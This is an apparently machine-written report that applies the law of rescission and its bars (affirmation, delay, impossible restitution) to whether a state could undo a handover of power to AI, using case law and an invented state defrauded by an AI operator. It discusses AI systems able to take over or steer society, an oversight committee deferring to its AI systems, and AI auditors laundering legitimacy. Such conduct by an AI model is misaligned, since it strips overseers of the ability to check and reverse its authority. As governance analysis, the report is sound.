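# Bars to rescission and the irreversibility of handing power to AI

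## What is rescission, and what would it mean to rescind a handover to AI?

Rescission undoes a transaction, so that each side returns what it received and the law treats the deal as though it had never been made. It is available to people whose consent was improperly obtained through a lie, a threat or the abuse of a position of influence. Courts grant it in England, Australia and other countries that took their law from England. It usually applies to contracts, but also to deeds, gifts and other transfers of property (Bant 2012, *Reconsidering the Role of Election in Rescission*). Wronged parties can lose the right to rescind by choosing to keep the deal or waiting too long. They can also lose it if the parties can't be put back where they were, or if outsiders have since acquired rights. Lawyers call each of these circumstances a bar to rescission.

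Governments and firms may transfer authority from people to AI systems and later find that they did so on false information. Whether they could take it back would depend on factors that closely resemble the bars to rescission: what they did after finding out, how long they waited, what remained of the old institutions, and who had come to rely on the new arrangement. Judges have dealt with similar questions for more than 150 years, though in disputes over shares, ships and shops.

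In June 1954 Glen Kruger bought a fruit shop in Brisbane for £700, under a contract which stated that takings averaged £100 a week. In his first full week he took £44 12s. 1d. He consulted his solicitors at the end of that week and sued within days. The seller's statement was fraudulent, and in *Alati v Kruger* (1955) the High Court of Australia set out three options for a buyer in that position. He could keep the shop and sue on the broken promise about takings, or keep it and claim, as damages for fraud, the difference between the price and what the business was really worth. Or, if he could return substantially what he had received, he could give the shop back and recover his £700 with interest, plus compensation for what he had lost by running it.

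Only the last of these is rescission, which requires both parties to give back what they received. The trial judge ordered Kruger to return the lease and fittings and pay a reasonable rent for the time he had held them, and ordered the seller to repay the price. The High Court varied the terms but upheld the rescission.

### Void, voidable and terminated

A contract that one side may rescind is voidable, which means it stays valid unless the wronged party chooses to set it aside. A void contract has no legal effect from the start, whatever anyone chooses.

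The difference between a void and a voidable sale matters most to people outside the deal. Suppose a swindler talks an owner into selling a car and then resells it. If the original sale was void, the swindler never owned the car, and the owner can reclaim it from whoever has it now. If the sale was voidable, the swindler owned the car for the time being, and an honest buyer who paid before the owner rescinded can normally keep it.

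Lawyers have sometimes also used "rescission" to mean termination, which ends a contract only for the future, after the other side has seriously broken it. In *McDonald v Dennys Lascelles Ltd*, an Australian case of 1933, Justice Dixon explained that termination frees both parties from further performance but preserves any rights they have already acquired unconditionally. IndiaCorpLaw's *Rescission and Repudiatory Breach* quotes a passage in which the House of Lords later took the same position for England. For example, a customer who terminates a five-year service contract in year three stops paying and may claim damages. A customer who rescinds it claims back the payments already made and must account for the service already received.

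The wronged party can rescind without a judge's permission by telling the other side unequivocally that the deal is off. Bant explains that a letter, a demand for the price back, or the start of a lawsuit is enough. On the view the judges took in *Alati v Kruger*, the court then decides only whether the rescission was valid and makes the orders needed to carry it out. Other authorities hold that, outside fraud and duress, the court itself rescinds at the claimant's request. Bant agrees with a leading textbook that the cases on this point cannot be reconciled.

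Giving notice of rescission is risky, because a party that had no right to rescind can end up worse off than if it had done nothing. In the Court of Appeal case *C Challenger* (2022), a company had hired a very large crude oil carrier that burned more fuel than its owner's figures had indicated, and announced that it was rescinding the contract. The trial judge held that the company had no right to rescind, so the announcement was itself a breach of contract and made the company liable to the owner for damages.

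### Common law, equity and the grounds

English law developed in two sets of courts. The common law courts applied comparatively fixed rules, and the Court of Chancery applied equity, a body of principles that softened those rules where they caused injustice. The same judges now apply both, but the rules on rescission still differ between common law and equity.

At common law a party can rescind only for fraud or duress, and must be able to return exactly what they received, in the same condition. Kruger might have failed that test, because the business had declined since he bought it. Equity is less strict. It allows rescission for many more reasons, and its courts can take an account of profits, order an allowance for deterioration and do what the High Court called "practically just" between the parties.

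Four grounds for rescission matter here. Haynes Boone's *Implicit Misrepresentations and Reservation of Rights* defines misrepresentation as an untrue statement of fact or law that leads the other party to make the contract. Duress is illegitimate pressure that causes a party to agree. Undue influence is the abuse of a relationship in which one person trusts or depends on another. An unconscionable bargain is an oppressive deal that one side obtains by knowingly exploiting a serious weakness in the other, such as illness, poverty or ignorance.

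Misrepresentation need not be dishonest. It becomes fraud when the speaker knows the statement is false or does not care whether it is true, and this changes what the victim must prove. If there was no fraud, the victim must show that it would not have made the contract, or not on the same terms, without the statement. The hirer in *C Challenger* could not show this. The owner had negligently given wrong figures, but the judge found that the parties would have signed the same terms anyway.

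Pressure is harder to classify, since most bargaining involves some. *Setting Aside a Contract* (Goudie, 2021) takes the modern test from a dispute between Pakistan's national airline and Times Travel, a small family-owned ticket agency. The threat must be illegitimate and must have caused the agreement. If the pressure is economic, the victim must also have had no reasonable alternative to giving in. A threat to do something lawful, such as declining to renew a contract, can sometimes count as illegitimate. But the UK Supreme Court kept that possibility very narrow, as Travers Smith stresses in *Lawful Act Economic Duress*, and the agency lost.

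Undue influence occurs mostly in private life. In a 2025 mortgage case, the Supreme Court began by observing that certain non-commercial relationships carry a heightened risk of it. The Court gave husband and wife as an obvious example, quoted in *Banks Beware!* (Madge-Wyld and Allan, 2025).

### Four ways to lose the right

Proving one of these grounds gives a party the right to rescind. Any of the following takes it away:

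- Affirmation: the wronged party shows, by words or conduct, that it has chosen to keep a transaction it could have set aside.
- Delay: the party waits so long that relief would now be unjust. Equity's name for this rule is laches.
- Impossibility of *restitutio in integrum*, which is Latin for restoring the parties to the positions they held before the transaction. The party who rescinds owes counter-restitution, meaning that it must give back what it got from the other side, and if neither the thing nor a fair substitute can go back, the right fails.
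- Third-party rights: a good-faith purchaser, someone who pays for property without notice of the defect in the seller's title, has acquired what the wronged party wants returned.

Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, English judges may also refuse rescission and award damages instead if there was no fraud. The judge in *C Challenger* would have used this power if necessary, because accurate fuel figures would have lowered the ship's hire of $30,500 a day by only $500.

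Tamblyn, in *Separating Rescission and Restitution*, argues that affirmation is the only item that belongs on the list of bars. In his scheme, rescission would only cancel the contract, and a separate claim with its own defences would decide who returns what.

His complaint against the received view concerns a claimant who was forced into a contract, has performed part of it, and cannot give back what she has received. On that view she therefore cannot rescind, so she recovers nothing and must go on performing and paying under a deal that everyone agrees was extorted. If the court cancelled the contract and settled the accounts afterwards, she would at least be free of her remaining obligations.

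This is a proposal for reform, and the accepted view keeps all four bars. But the argument is especially strong when an institution cannot be restored. Under the accepted view, a government deceived into dismantling its tax office could be bound to keep paying the operator that deceived it, unless it had a separate ground for terminating the contract.

### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

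A handover transfers authority from people or human institutions to AI systems. In March 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who calls it a "handoff", distinguished two kinds. In a decision handover, AI systems make the decisions, whether or not people could still overrule them. This includes cases where a person formally approves each step but in practice accepts whatever the system recommends. In a trust handover, AI systems could do serious harm if they chose to, and people rely on them not to.

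People can hand over trust to an AI without handing over decisions, or decisions without trust. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be entirely honest, obey every instruction and leave when told to, yet be the wrong person to run the charity because her values and appetite for risk would take it in a direction the board doesn't want. The board can trust her but still have good reason not to leave the decisions to her. In the reverse case, an AI system controls its own data centre and could seize far more if it tried, while people still approve every important decision. Kokotajlo thinks something close to this will probably happen, with those in charge of powerful AI handing over trust too early and decisions too late.

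Both kinds of handover can be small or large. A programmer who lets an AI system write her code, knowing that it could plant a security hole she would never notice, has made a small trust handover. If she also stops choosing how to structure the program and accepts each suggestion at a glance, she has made a small decision handover. On a larger scale, a team can let an AI system set its research priorities, and a company can let its AI systems design their own successors and guard the network they run on.

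As an example at the scale of a state, Kokotajlo cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario he co-wrote. In it, an American oversight committee has full legal command of its AI systems but readily approves a treaty the systems negotiated, because every time it objected in the past, it ended up conceding that it was wrong. At the scale of humanity, the terms describe a world in which some set of AI systems could take over if they tried, or already steer the general course of society.

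Critics find the boundary unclear, and they have a point. A firm's employees could ruin it if they all decided to, but few people would say the shareholders had handed over trust to them, because incentives and mutual suspicion make such a conspiracy unlikely. By the same reasoning, whether people have handed over trust to AI depends heavily on how many separate AI systems hold the authority and how well people can use one to check another. The boundary of a decision handover is also unclear. A president who makes every decision personally, but from briefings that an AI system wrote, has given away more power than the organisation chart shows. It seems better to treat both kinds of handover as matters of degree, and to ask how easily people could reverse them.

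Rescinding a decision handover would mean that people once again made the decisions, with enough staff and knowledge to make them competently. Rescinding a trust handover would mean that people no longer depended on the systems' restraint, though they would still depend on it throughout the attempt. A court order cancelling the contract achieves neither by itself, because someone has to give up control and someone else has to be there to take it. Switching the systems off isn't enough either, because, like termination, it prevents further decisions but leaves in place everything the systems have already decided.

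### An invented state

In this hypothetical case, a state signs an agreement in year 0 giving an AI operator control of its taxes, benefits and electricity grid. Before the signing, the operator shows ministers test results it has falsified and hints that it may withdraw other services the state already needs. After the signing, the state gradually reduces its own staff.

| Year | Event in the invented case | Officials the state employs |
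|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state signs the agreement | 10,000 |
| 3 | The state discovers the fraud | 4,000 |
| 4 | The government extends the agreement without legal advice | |
| 5 | The government gives notice of rescission | 200 |

By year 5 the state has paid 2.0 billion in fees for services worth 1.5 billion, and 400,000 people hold permits, land titles or pensions that the system granted.

No court appears to have ruled on a case like this. This report uses the law of rescission as a test because it offers a developed set of reasons why a bad transaction can become impossible to undo. The report does not try to predict what a judge would order. Whether contract law fits a transfer of governing power at all is a separate question.

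English law lets a state plead that its consent was defective. In 2013 Ukraine issued bonds worth 3 billion dollars to Russia. It did not repay them when they fell due in 2015. When the bondholders' trustee sued, Ukraine argued that Russian threats had forced it to borrow, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court allowed that defence to go to trial. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*, the majority applied the ordinary rule, under which a contract is voidable if illegitimate pressure brought it about. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Allows Ukraine to Defend Claim Under Eurobonds* (2023) describes the case as apparently the first to consider duress by sanctions or threats of force against a state. The court did not decide whether there was duress, and the case concerned a bond, which is very different from a tax system.

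The invented state's best ground is fraud, which is a ground for rescission both at common law and in equity. The operator showed ministers test results it knew were false in order to win the agreement. Duress, based on the operator's hint about withdrawing services, is a weaker ground. If the operator was free to stop supplying them, it threatened only a lawful act, and there is little scope for claiming duress on that basis after the Times Travel decision. If it had promised to keep supplying them, it was threatening a breach of contract, and the state's dependence would help to show that ministers had no reasonable alternative. Undue influence and unconscionable bargain fit badly because judges developed both mainly to protect vulnerable individuals, and a government with its own ministries and lawyers would struggle to show that it was similarly vulnerable.

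The agreement involves both kinds of handover. Control of the grid is a trust handover from the first day, because a system that runs a grid can also black it out. The operator's systems decide taxes and benefits from year 0, but thousands of officials can still check an assessment and overrule it then. Once only 200 officials are left, their power to overrule is mostly formal.

So the state had a good claim in year 0 but did not know it, and later events made rescission harder. The 400,000 holders of permits, titles and pensions had no part in the fraud. The fees can be returned, but the services have been used and most of the officials have left. Of those officials, 6,000 left before the state discovered the fraud, and another 3,800 left in the two years between the discovery and the notice, when the government also signed an extension.

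## When does carrying on or waiting give up the right to rescind?

Kruger sued within days of learning his fruit shop's real takings, but few people move so fast. A buyer who discovers a fraud may carry on with the deal for months because they need the goods, hope the seller will put things right, or fear the cost of a lawsuit. Two bars to rescission, affirmation and laches, can apply to such a buyer. A single act on the day after the discovery can amount to affirmation. Laches depends on how much time has passed and what happened meanwhile, and it can defeat someone who never made a conscious choice.

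### A choice that cannot be taken back

Lawyers call the choice between rescinding and affirming an election. *Election Defined* (Frey 2026) illustrates it with a founding case, *Clough v London and North Western Railway* (1871). The London Pianoforte Company sold nine pianos to a man named Adams for £205. Adams paid £68 in cash and promised the rest within four months, and the company sent the pianos to Clough in Liverpool, who was supposedly Adams's shipping agent. The company then found out that Adams had never intended to pay. In the litigation it claimed the pianos back on the ground of fraud, and the court held that making this claim was itself the election to rescind. The election undid the contract from the start and made the pianos the company's again, and the company could not reverse it.

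Affirming the contract is just as final. If the company had known its position and gone on demanding the balance, it could have lost its right to the pianos, even if Adams had done nothing in reliance on the demand. The judges in *Clough* allowed a defrauded party time to decide, but the party risked losing the right to rescind if an innocent outsider acquired the property in the meantime or the delay affected even the fraudster's position.

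It is hard to explain why affirmation should be final, when someone who tells a fraudster "I won't sue you" can normally sue anyway unless the fraudster gave something in return or relied on the statement. Frey examines the usual explanations and finds none of them convincing. Judges say that nobody can have their cake and eat it, which is only a metaphor. They also appeal to the other side's need for certainty, but comparable rules protect only people who relied on what they heard. A third argument is that victims should not be free to speculate at the other side's expense, but the other side is usually the one that did wrong.

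On the orthodox modern view, the only legal power involved is the power to rescind, and "affirmation" is a loose label for whatever prevents someone from using it. Frey argues that there is also a power to affirm, and that using either power destroys the other. His account fits the cases better, because courts treat affirmation as final without asking whether anyone relied on it. But it leaves open why the law should give anyone a power to affirm. Frey's tentative answer for cases like *Clough* is that the victim's first consent was defective, so the law offers a chance to give sound consent. If that is right, an affirmation based on the same bad information as the original agreement does not cure the defect.

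### What counts as affirming

A party's conduct gives up the right to rescind only if it would clearly show the other side that he has chosen to keep the contract. In *Long v Lloyd* (1958) a haulier paid £750 for a lorry that the seller had described as in exceptional condition. On an early trip the dynamo failed, an oil seal leaked and a wheel turned out to be cracked. The haulier complained, accepted the seller's offer to pay half the cost of a reconditioned dynamo, and sent the lorry to Middlesbrough the next day. It broke down, and he tried to rescind. The Court of Appeal held that he was too late. He could fairly use the first trip to test the lorry, but he accepted it when he sent it out again knowing about the defects.

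Robert Smitt waited much longer and kept his right to rescind. In May 1922 he agreed to buy an Australian farm for £3,755 after the seller lied about the soil quality and the amount of cleared land. By December he knew that two of the seller's three main statements were false, and by about February he knew about the third. He stayed on the farm, wrote to the seller that he intended to sell it, and sued only at the end of May 1923. The High Court of Australia upheld his right in *Brown v Smitt* (1924). Two of the judges explained that he had never expressly confirmed the purchase, and that his letter didn't clearly confirm it either, since it also complained that the farm was "not in the same street" as the one he had bought. His delay hadn't altered the seller's position or affected outsiders.

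These two results are hard to reconcile. Smitt was defrauded, whereas the lorry's seller had made an honest mistake, and courts are readier to let an honest seller treat a sale as final. It may also matter that a farmer with livestock cannot leave a farm as easily as a haulier can leave a lorry in the yard. If so, staying with something one depends on should weigh less against rescission than choosing to use it again.

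A party that isn't ready to decide can write to the other side reserving its rights, so that it can continue for now without giving up the option to rescind. This usually works, but the judges in *C Challenger* set a limit. A company that had hired an oil carrier complained for months about the ship's fuel consumption and reserved its rights in general terms. In July 2017 it ordered the ship to carry a cargo from Southwold, on the English coast, to Malaysia. The voyage would take almost two months and leave the ship in the Far East, where the owner would struggle to find new work for it without first paying for a long empty voyage. The order contained no reservation, and the company's recent letters had mostly been about other matters, such as a broken turbocharger.

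The trial judge held that giving this order affirmed the contract. The Court of Appeal agreed, although it had already dismissed the appeal on another ground. Under the test it approved, a party that has reserved its rights usually does not affirm the contract by performing its own obligations while it assesses its position. But it may affirm the contract, even if its letters reserve its rights, by demanding substantial performance that will lead the other side or outsiders to change their positions. A week after the voyage order, the hirer warned more clearly that it might rescind, but nobody argued that this could undo an affirmation already made.

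A party that rescinds wrongly is in breach, as the hirer found, but one that keeps performing until a court rules may pay large sums that it never recovers. Lord Justice Males doubted that an urgent application to court would solve this, since the trial in *C Challenger* had taken ten days. The parties can agree that performance in the meantime will not count against either of them, but one side may refuse. Davies and Hare, in *Limits of rescission for misrepresentation*, describe similar pressure on investors whose contracts state that the bank made no representations. Such an investor may be in breach if it rescinds, so it is tempted to delay, and risks losing the right by doing so.

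### Knowing the facts and knowing the right

A party has to know the facts before it can affirm, so merely suspecting them does not necessarily end its right to rescind. In *Hayward v Zurich* (2016) an insurer suspected that an injured worker was exaggerating but could not prove it, and settled his claim. Proof later emerged that he had recovered a year before the settlement, and the Supreme Court allowed the insurer to set the settlement aside.

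In *Peyman v Lanjani* (1985) the Court of Appeal added the requirement that the party know it has the right to rescind. Lanjani had obtained the lease of a restaurant by having an associate impersonate him to the landlord's agent, because he spoke no English and it seemed doubtful that the landlord would accept him. Peyman agreed to take over the lease, but he was entitled to withdraw because the impersonation had made Lanjani's title defective. Even after he knew about the impersonation, Peyman moved into the restaurant and paid £10,000. He did not learn that he could rescind until he consulted new solicitors. The court held that he had not affirmed the contract, because he could not make an irrevocable choice without knowing that he had a choice.

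Forty years later the Court of Appeal in *URE Energy Limited v Notting Hill Genesis* (2025) applied the same rule to less sympathetic facts. URE, a start-up, supplied electricity to a housing association under a contract that let URE terminate if the association merged without URE's approval. The association merged in April 2018. URE's owner, Gary Ensor, knew about the merger, welcomed it and kept supplying power for months. In October the association dropped its plans for the long-term contract that URE needed to survive. URE's solicitor then pointed out the merger clause, and URE terminated and claimed almost £4 million.

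Ensor had only skimmed the contract and thought the clause dealt with insolvency. He did not know of the right, so the court held that URE had not affirmed the contract by carrying on. Lord Justice Males found this counter-intuitive and, on the facts, unmeritorious, but *Peyman* bound the court. URE had an express right to terminate, whereas Peyman had claimed a right to rescind under the general law, but the court saw no reason of principle to treat the two differently.

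The rule has eminent critics, whom Males quoted. Kenneth Handley argued that it would encourage perjury and reward people who avoid taking advice. In an earlier insurance case, Mr Justice Leggatt objected that ignorance of the law is not normally an excuse. He added that the other side can rarely prove what a party knew, because legal advice is confidential. Males accepted that these objections have force but defended the principle behind *Peyman*, that it is unfair for people to lose a choice they do not know they have. He saw the difficulty as a conflict between this principle and another, that business people must be able to rely on how things appear.

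Judges have several ways to limit a party's ability to plead ignorance of its rights. They presume that a party with a lawyer knew its rights, and the party can usually rebut this only by disclosing the advice it received, as URE did. They are sceptical of convenient ignorance, and would be unlikely to believe a landlord who claimed not to know that he could evict a tenant for breaking the lease. Someone who deliberately avoids finding out may count as knowing. Finally, under the rule of estoppel, a party that has clearly indicated that it will not use a right cannot go back on this if the other side has relied on it to its detriment. This applies even if the party did not know it had the right. Estoppel would probably have defeated URE if the housing association could have shown that it lost anything by relying on URE's conduct.

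Stephenson Harwood's *Lessons on termination, affirmation and election* pairs *URE* with a 2026 case, *Actinon v Char Biocarbon*, which concerns the opposite danger: a party accepts the other side's termination notice because this suits it commercially, then realises later that it has given up a valuable claim for misrepresentation. A government that simply agreed to end its contract with an AI operator could make the same mistake.

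### When the pressure has ended

A victim of duress may know all the facts and its rights and still have no practical way to refuse. Its conduct therefore counts as affirmation only once the pressure has lifted. In *The Atlantic Baron* (1979), a Korean shipyard demanded 10 per cent more for a tanker after the dollar fell. The buyer had already arranged a profitable charter for the ship and could not afford to lose it, so it agreed to pay, under protest. The judge found this to be economic duress.

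The buyer still lost. It made its final payments without protest, took delivery in November 1974, and did not ask for the extra money back until July 1975. It had never intended to give up its claim, but the judge went by its conduct. Protesting was no longer dangerous by the time of the final payments, so the judge held that paying without protest and then waiting eight months amounted to affirmation.

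This gives the victim of a one-off threat a clear moment to object. Someone who will keep needing the same supplier has no such moment, because they may make each payment under the same fear as the last. A court would have to ask whether the supplier was still threatening anything, since ordinary dependence on a supplier is not duress.

### When delay alone is enough

In *The Lindsay Petroleum Company v Hurd and Others*, an 1874 appeal from Canada, Lord Selborne gave the statement of laches that lawyers still use, and said it was not a technical rule. Delay matters where granting the remedy would be practically unjust, either because a court could fairly treat the claimant's behaviour as giving up the claim, or because the claimant's conduct and neglect have put the other side in a position where enforcing the remedy would be unreasonable. Judges look at how long the claimant waited and what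 each side did in the meantime.

*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) is the best-known example involving undue influence. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave most of her property to its mother superior. The rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. She left in 1879, and in 1885 she sued for what remained of her gifts. The Court of Appeal agreed that she had made them under undue influence and could have recovered what was left if she had acted promptly. But a majority refused her claim because she had waited about six years after leaving, with access to independent advice, before suing.

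Her time did not start to run while she remained under the superior's influence. In fraud cases, delay ordinarily counts only after the victim discovers the truth. Where a statutory time limit applies in England, the Limitation Act 1980 postpones its start until the victim discovers the fraud or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Time may therefore run against a victim who never looks and remains unaware of the fraud.

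The Court of Appeal's decision in *Leaf v International Galleries* (1950) is hard to reconcile with all this. A man bought a painting that the gallery honestly but wrongly described as a Constable. He learned the truth five years later, when he tried to sell it, and acted at once, but the court still refused rescission. Lord Justice Denning reasoned that a buyer loses the right to reject defective goods after a reasonable time, and that an innocent misrepresentation should not give the buyer any longer.

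In *Salt v Stratstone* (2015) the Court of Appeal doubted that reasoning. A dealer had misled a customer into buying a Cadillac, and the court held that the customer could still return it despite having registered it. Davies and Hare explain that, in the court's view, the passage of time should bar rescission only where the defendant establishes laches. Both cases were decided by the Court of Appeal, so *Salt* did not formally overrule *Leaf*. The reasoning in *Salt* is more persuasive, at least where there was fraud. An honest gallery has some claim to treat a five-year-old sale as closed, but a fraudster who has hidden the truth should not benefit from the years it took to come out.

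Once victims do know, they cannot wait indefinitely to decide whether to rescind. In *Re Goldcorp Exchange* (1995), customers who had bought gold bullion first claimed to own it, turned to rescission only as a fallback, and failed. Davies and Hare conclude that claimants must choose promptly and cannot wait to see how things turn out. Frey finds no general duty to choose within a reasonable time, and thinks delay amounts to affirmation only when it makes the choice unmistakable. The two views may differ little in practice, because the longer people stay silent about a fraud they fully understand, the more their silence looks like a decision to keep the contract. The judges in *C Challenger* accepted that even a written reservation of rights does not prevent this indefinitely.

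### The year 4 extension and the two years of waiting

In the invented case, the state discovered the fraud in year 3, extended the agreement in year 4 without legal advice, and gave notice of rescission in year 5.

The extension is the greater threat to the state's claim. Smitt only stayed on his farm, but this state asked for more of the service it had been tricked into buying. Its request resembles the voyage order in *C Challenger*, because the operator would naturally commit staff and equipment in reliance on it. The state knew the facts by then, so it has affirmed the contract unless it can show that it did not know its rights.

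*Peyman* gives the state a weak argument here. Governments employ lawyers, and a court would start by presuming that those lawyers had done their job. The state would have to open its files to show that nobody had advised ministers about rescission. If the files showed that a minister had avoided the question because she feared the answer, the plea of ignorance would fail. A judge would also be sceptical of the plea. In *URE* the Court of Appeal said that people in business can fairly be expected to know about the right to rescind for misrepresentation, and the same surely applies to ministers who have just found out that a supplier lied to them.

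Even if the state proved that it had been ignorant, the operator might rely on estoppel by showing that it had spent money because of the extension. But estoppel depends on what is equitable, and a court might hesitate to apply it in favour of a company that had falsified its test results.

The state would do better to challenge the extension itself. If the operator won it with a second set of false results, the state's new consent was as defective as the old one. If the operator renewed its hint about withdrawing other services, the state, unlike the buyer in *The Atlantic Baron*, could argue that it was still under pressure when it signed. It would still have to show that the pressure was illegitimate, and needing the operator badly isn't enough to show that.

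Without further evidence of this kind, the extension probably affirms the agreement. The state could still claim damages for fraud, but it would have lost the right to undo the transaction.

The delay is easier to excuse. The first three years should not count as laches, because the state didn't know about the fraud. A court applying a statutory time limit, though, might ask whether proper testing would have exposed it sooner. That leaves two years, much less than Miss Allcard's six. Laches mainly guards against injustice to the party resisting the claim, here the operator, and the loss of officials in those two years hurt the state far more. Any new investment by the operator would count against the state, as would new commitments to outsiders. If there had been no extension, and the state had used the two years to prepare to run its own services again, a court could well have forgiven the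 wait. Claims to land and sovereignty, where people may wait for generations, raise separate problems.

A well-advised state would have written to the operator in year 3 to name the fraud and reserve its right to rescind. It would then have bought only as much service as it needed to keep taxes, benefits and electricity going while it rebuilt its own staff. A government can preserve its right to rescind and still lose the officials it needs to make rescission work, because a letter alone does not keep them in their jobs.

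### Judging a system from inside it

Now suppose that the state had never discovered the fraud. Ministers rely on briefings written by the operator's system, and citizens use the same system to learn what they owe and what they are due. Nobody can affirm, because nobody knows the facts. Time doesn't run against people who have not discovered a fraud or are still under someone's influence, so the right to rescind could survive for decades. But people will not use it while they remain unaware of the fraud or under that influence.

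Meanwhile, the other bars to rescission can strengthen whether or not the state knows about the fraud, as outsiders acquire permits and pensions in good faith and experienced officials retire. In the invented case, most officials had left before the state knew enough to affirm the handover. The state could pass the reversibility threshold, the point after which it cannot rebuild lost capacity through normal institutional processes, without making any choice that a court would hold against it.

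The rules on affirmation and delay assume that the victim eventually escapes the other party's influence. Miss Allcard left the sisterhood, and from then on the court could fairly expect her to take advice and decide. The population of a state cannot leave its tax system or power grid in the same way, and a rule that counts delay only from the victim's release does not help people who are never released.

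An obvious objection is that this argument applies too broadly. People depend on doctors, banks and power companies, and learn most of what they know about these services from the providers, yet nobody thinks this makes their consent worthless. If dependence alone invalidated acceptance, no long-lasting public arrangement could be settled, even one that people like and would choose again. It would also be condescending to tell citizens who are content with an AI-run benefits system that they cannot really mean it.

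The reply is right about dependence in general, but patients can get a second opinion and bank customers can read a newspaper or move their money. Someone's acceptance means more when they have an alternative to the provider and a source of information the provider doesn't control. Both can shrink over time. In year 3 the invented state still has 4,000 officials, who could work through a sample of cases by hand and compare results, but by year 5 it has 200. A decision to keep the system in year 3, after such a check, would deserve a good deal of respect, and much more than the same decision made in year 5 based on the operator's own reports. Anyone judging whether a public has really accepted a handover should treat acceptance as a matter of degree in this way, although contract law doesn't treat affirmation like that.

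The fictional oversight committee in *AI 2027* is a borderline case. It defers to its AI systems because it has conceded every objection it has raised. If it had tested those concessions against independent evidence, its deference would be reasonable and much like an informed choice. But its long record of concessions would show little if the evidence that it had been wrong came from the AI systems.

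### Complaint procedures that almost never succeed

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that a right to complain can make the problem worse, even though one might hope it would show that people who don't object have accepted the arrangement. An institution opens a public register where people can contest an AI system's decisions. They see their objections recorded and apparently reviewed, and they feel heard. They don't notice that the auditors are also AI systems and that objections almost never succeed. The institution now looks fair and uses its improved standing to hand over more decisions. Sahoo calls this "legitimacy laundering".

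According to the paper, people may be slow to notice because a decision by a system with a known objective looks more impartial than the same decision by an official using personal judgement. Sahoo argues that this appearance of legitimacy is strongest in subjects too complex for people to check, where trust is also most dangerous.

Such a procedure creates misleading evidence of affirmation. The operator in the invented case could point out that everyone had a right to appeal and hardly anyone used it. Under *Peyman* and *Allcard*, silence would count against people only if they knew something was wrong, knew they could do something about it and were free to act. But someone who does not appeal because she has watched her neighbours' appeals fail may still formally meet all three conditions.

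Sahoo treats a falling rate of challenges as a warning that people are losing the ability to contest decisions, while an operator would present it as a sign of satisfaction. Comparing the appeals with an independent measure of error can help show who is right. Suppose, still in the invented state, that 20,000 people appeal against benefit decisions in one year and 20 succeed. A separate team then checks a random sample of decisions and finds that 5 per cent are wrong. If those who appeal are no more likely than anyone else to have received a wrong decision, about 1,000 of them should have won. The procedure is missing nearly all the errors, so the state can't treat the lack of complaints as consent. If the team had instead found an error rate of 0.1 per cent, about 20 appeals should have succeeded, which would give the operator's reading some support.

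Sahoo reports no measurements from a real complaints procedure. The paper's simulations model the decline of human institutions, and legitimacy laundering remains an argument about how people and institutions might behave. The argument is plausible where AI systems review other AI systems and nobody publishes how often complaints succeed. Where human reviewers regularly overturn decisions, a fall in complaints would be much better evidence that people are content. But whoever does the independent check must be able to recognise a wrong benefits decision without asking the operator. The invented state employed thousands of people who could do this when it discovered the fraud, and let most of them go before it tried to rescind.

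## What must each side give back, and what if it cannot?

A buyer who rescinds gets his money back but has to return what he bought. The common law courts took this literally. In *Clarke v Dickson* (1858), a man who said that fraud had led him to buy shares in a mining partnership tried to return them and recover the price. By then the partnership had become a company, which was in liquidation. Mr Justice Crompton held that the buyer could not rescind, because the shares he was offering were no longer the kind he had bought.

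Crompton compared him to a butcher who buys live cattle, slaughters them, sells the meat and then discovers that the farmer cheated him. The butcher has no cattle to return, so he can't have the whole price back. He must keep the bargain and sue the farmer for damages. Crompton's general rule was that a party cannot rescind once "his own act" has made it impossible to put both sides back where they started.

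On this approach, even ordinary use of the property could defeat a claim. In Kruger's case, the High Court of Australia accepted that occupying the fruit shop for two weeks might have barred him from rescinding at common law.

### From exact return to a fair settlement

Equity relaxed the rule in *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate Co* (1878). A Paris banker, Frédéric Émile d'Erlanger, led a group that paid £55,000 for the lease of Sombrero, a Caribbean island with phosphate to mine. The group formed a company, sold it the lease for £110,000 through a nominee, and invited the public to buy shares without disclosing the profit. The investors found out within months, and the company sued. The company had been mining the island, so it could not return the island untouched. The House of Lords let it rescind anyway, provided it gave back the island and accounted for what it had earned there.

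Lord Blackburn attributed the difference between common law and equity to procedure. A common law court could not calculate what a buyer owed for using property or wearing it out, so it left him to claim damages from a jury. Chancery could make those calculations, so it could settle for a result that was "practically just".

The looser rule still requires the victim to give something back. In *Spence v Crawford*, a 1939 Scottish case, the House of Lords ordered the return of shares to a seller whom the buyer had defrauded. Lord Wright said that even a fraudster "must not be robbed". A victim who got back what he gave and also kept what he received would be unjustly enriched, and rescission is meant to compensate people, not to punish them.

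Kruger's case tested how much could be missing when a buyer gave back what he had bought. By the trial, his shop was taking less than £15 a week and competing with a supermarket across the road. After the judge announced findings in Kruger's favour, but before the final order, he closed the business and left, and the landlords took back the premises. The seller could now recover neither the lease nor a working shop.

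The High Court still upheld the rescission. It asked whether restoration had been possible on the day Kruger sued, when he had held the shop for less than two weeks. The shop's later decline was not Kruger's fault, and he had no duty to keep working for nothing. The seller had known since the lawsuit began that the shop might be found to have been his all along. He could have offered to take it back or asked the court to appoint a manager, but he did neither.

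The trial judge had ordered repayment of the £700 only if Kruger returned the lease, which he could no longer do. The High Court replaced this condition with deductions. Kruger would hand over whatever fittings he still had, and the seller could subtract the value of the missing fittings, about £20 worth of stock, and any benefit Kruger had gained from using the property.

The judges said that a court might refuse relief to a buyer who threw away a valuable lease without giving the seller a reasonable chance to reclaim it. Justice Fullagar, who wrote separately, thought that a buyer who stays in possession after giving notice of rescission must take reasonable care of the property and, if it is a business, keep it running. In his view, the buyer may leave only after offering the property back to the seller.

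The Cadillac buyer in *Salt v Stratstone* benefited from a similar approach. He had paid £21,895 for a "brand new" car, according to The In-House Lawyer's *The Court of Appeal clarifies the law on remedies for misrepresentation*. The solicitor Greg Standing recounts that it was two years old and had been in a collision. The district judge awarded £3,000 in damages but refused rescission, for reasons that included the car's registration and loss of value (Henderson Chambers, 2015). The Court of Appeal held that neither prevented rescission, and Salt recovered the price. CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies when damages are recoverable in lieu of rescission* explains that if the dealer wanted an allowance for use or depreciation, it had to prove that justice required one.

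### A railway and a jet

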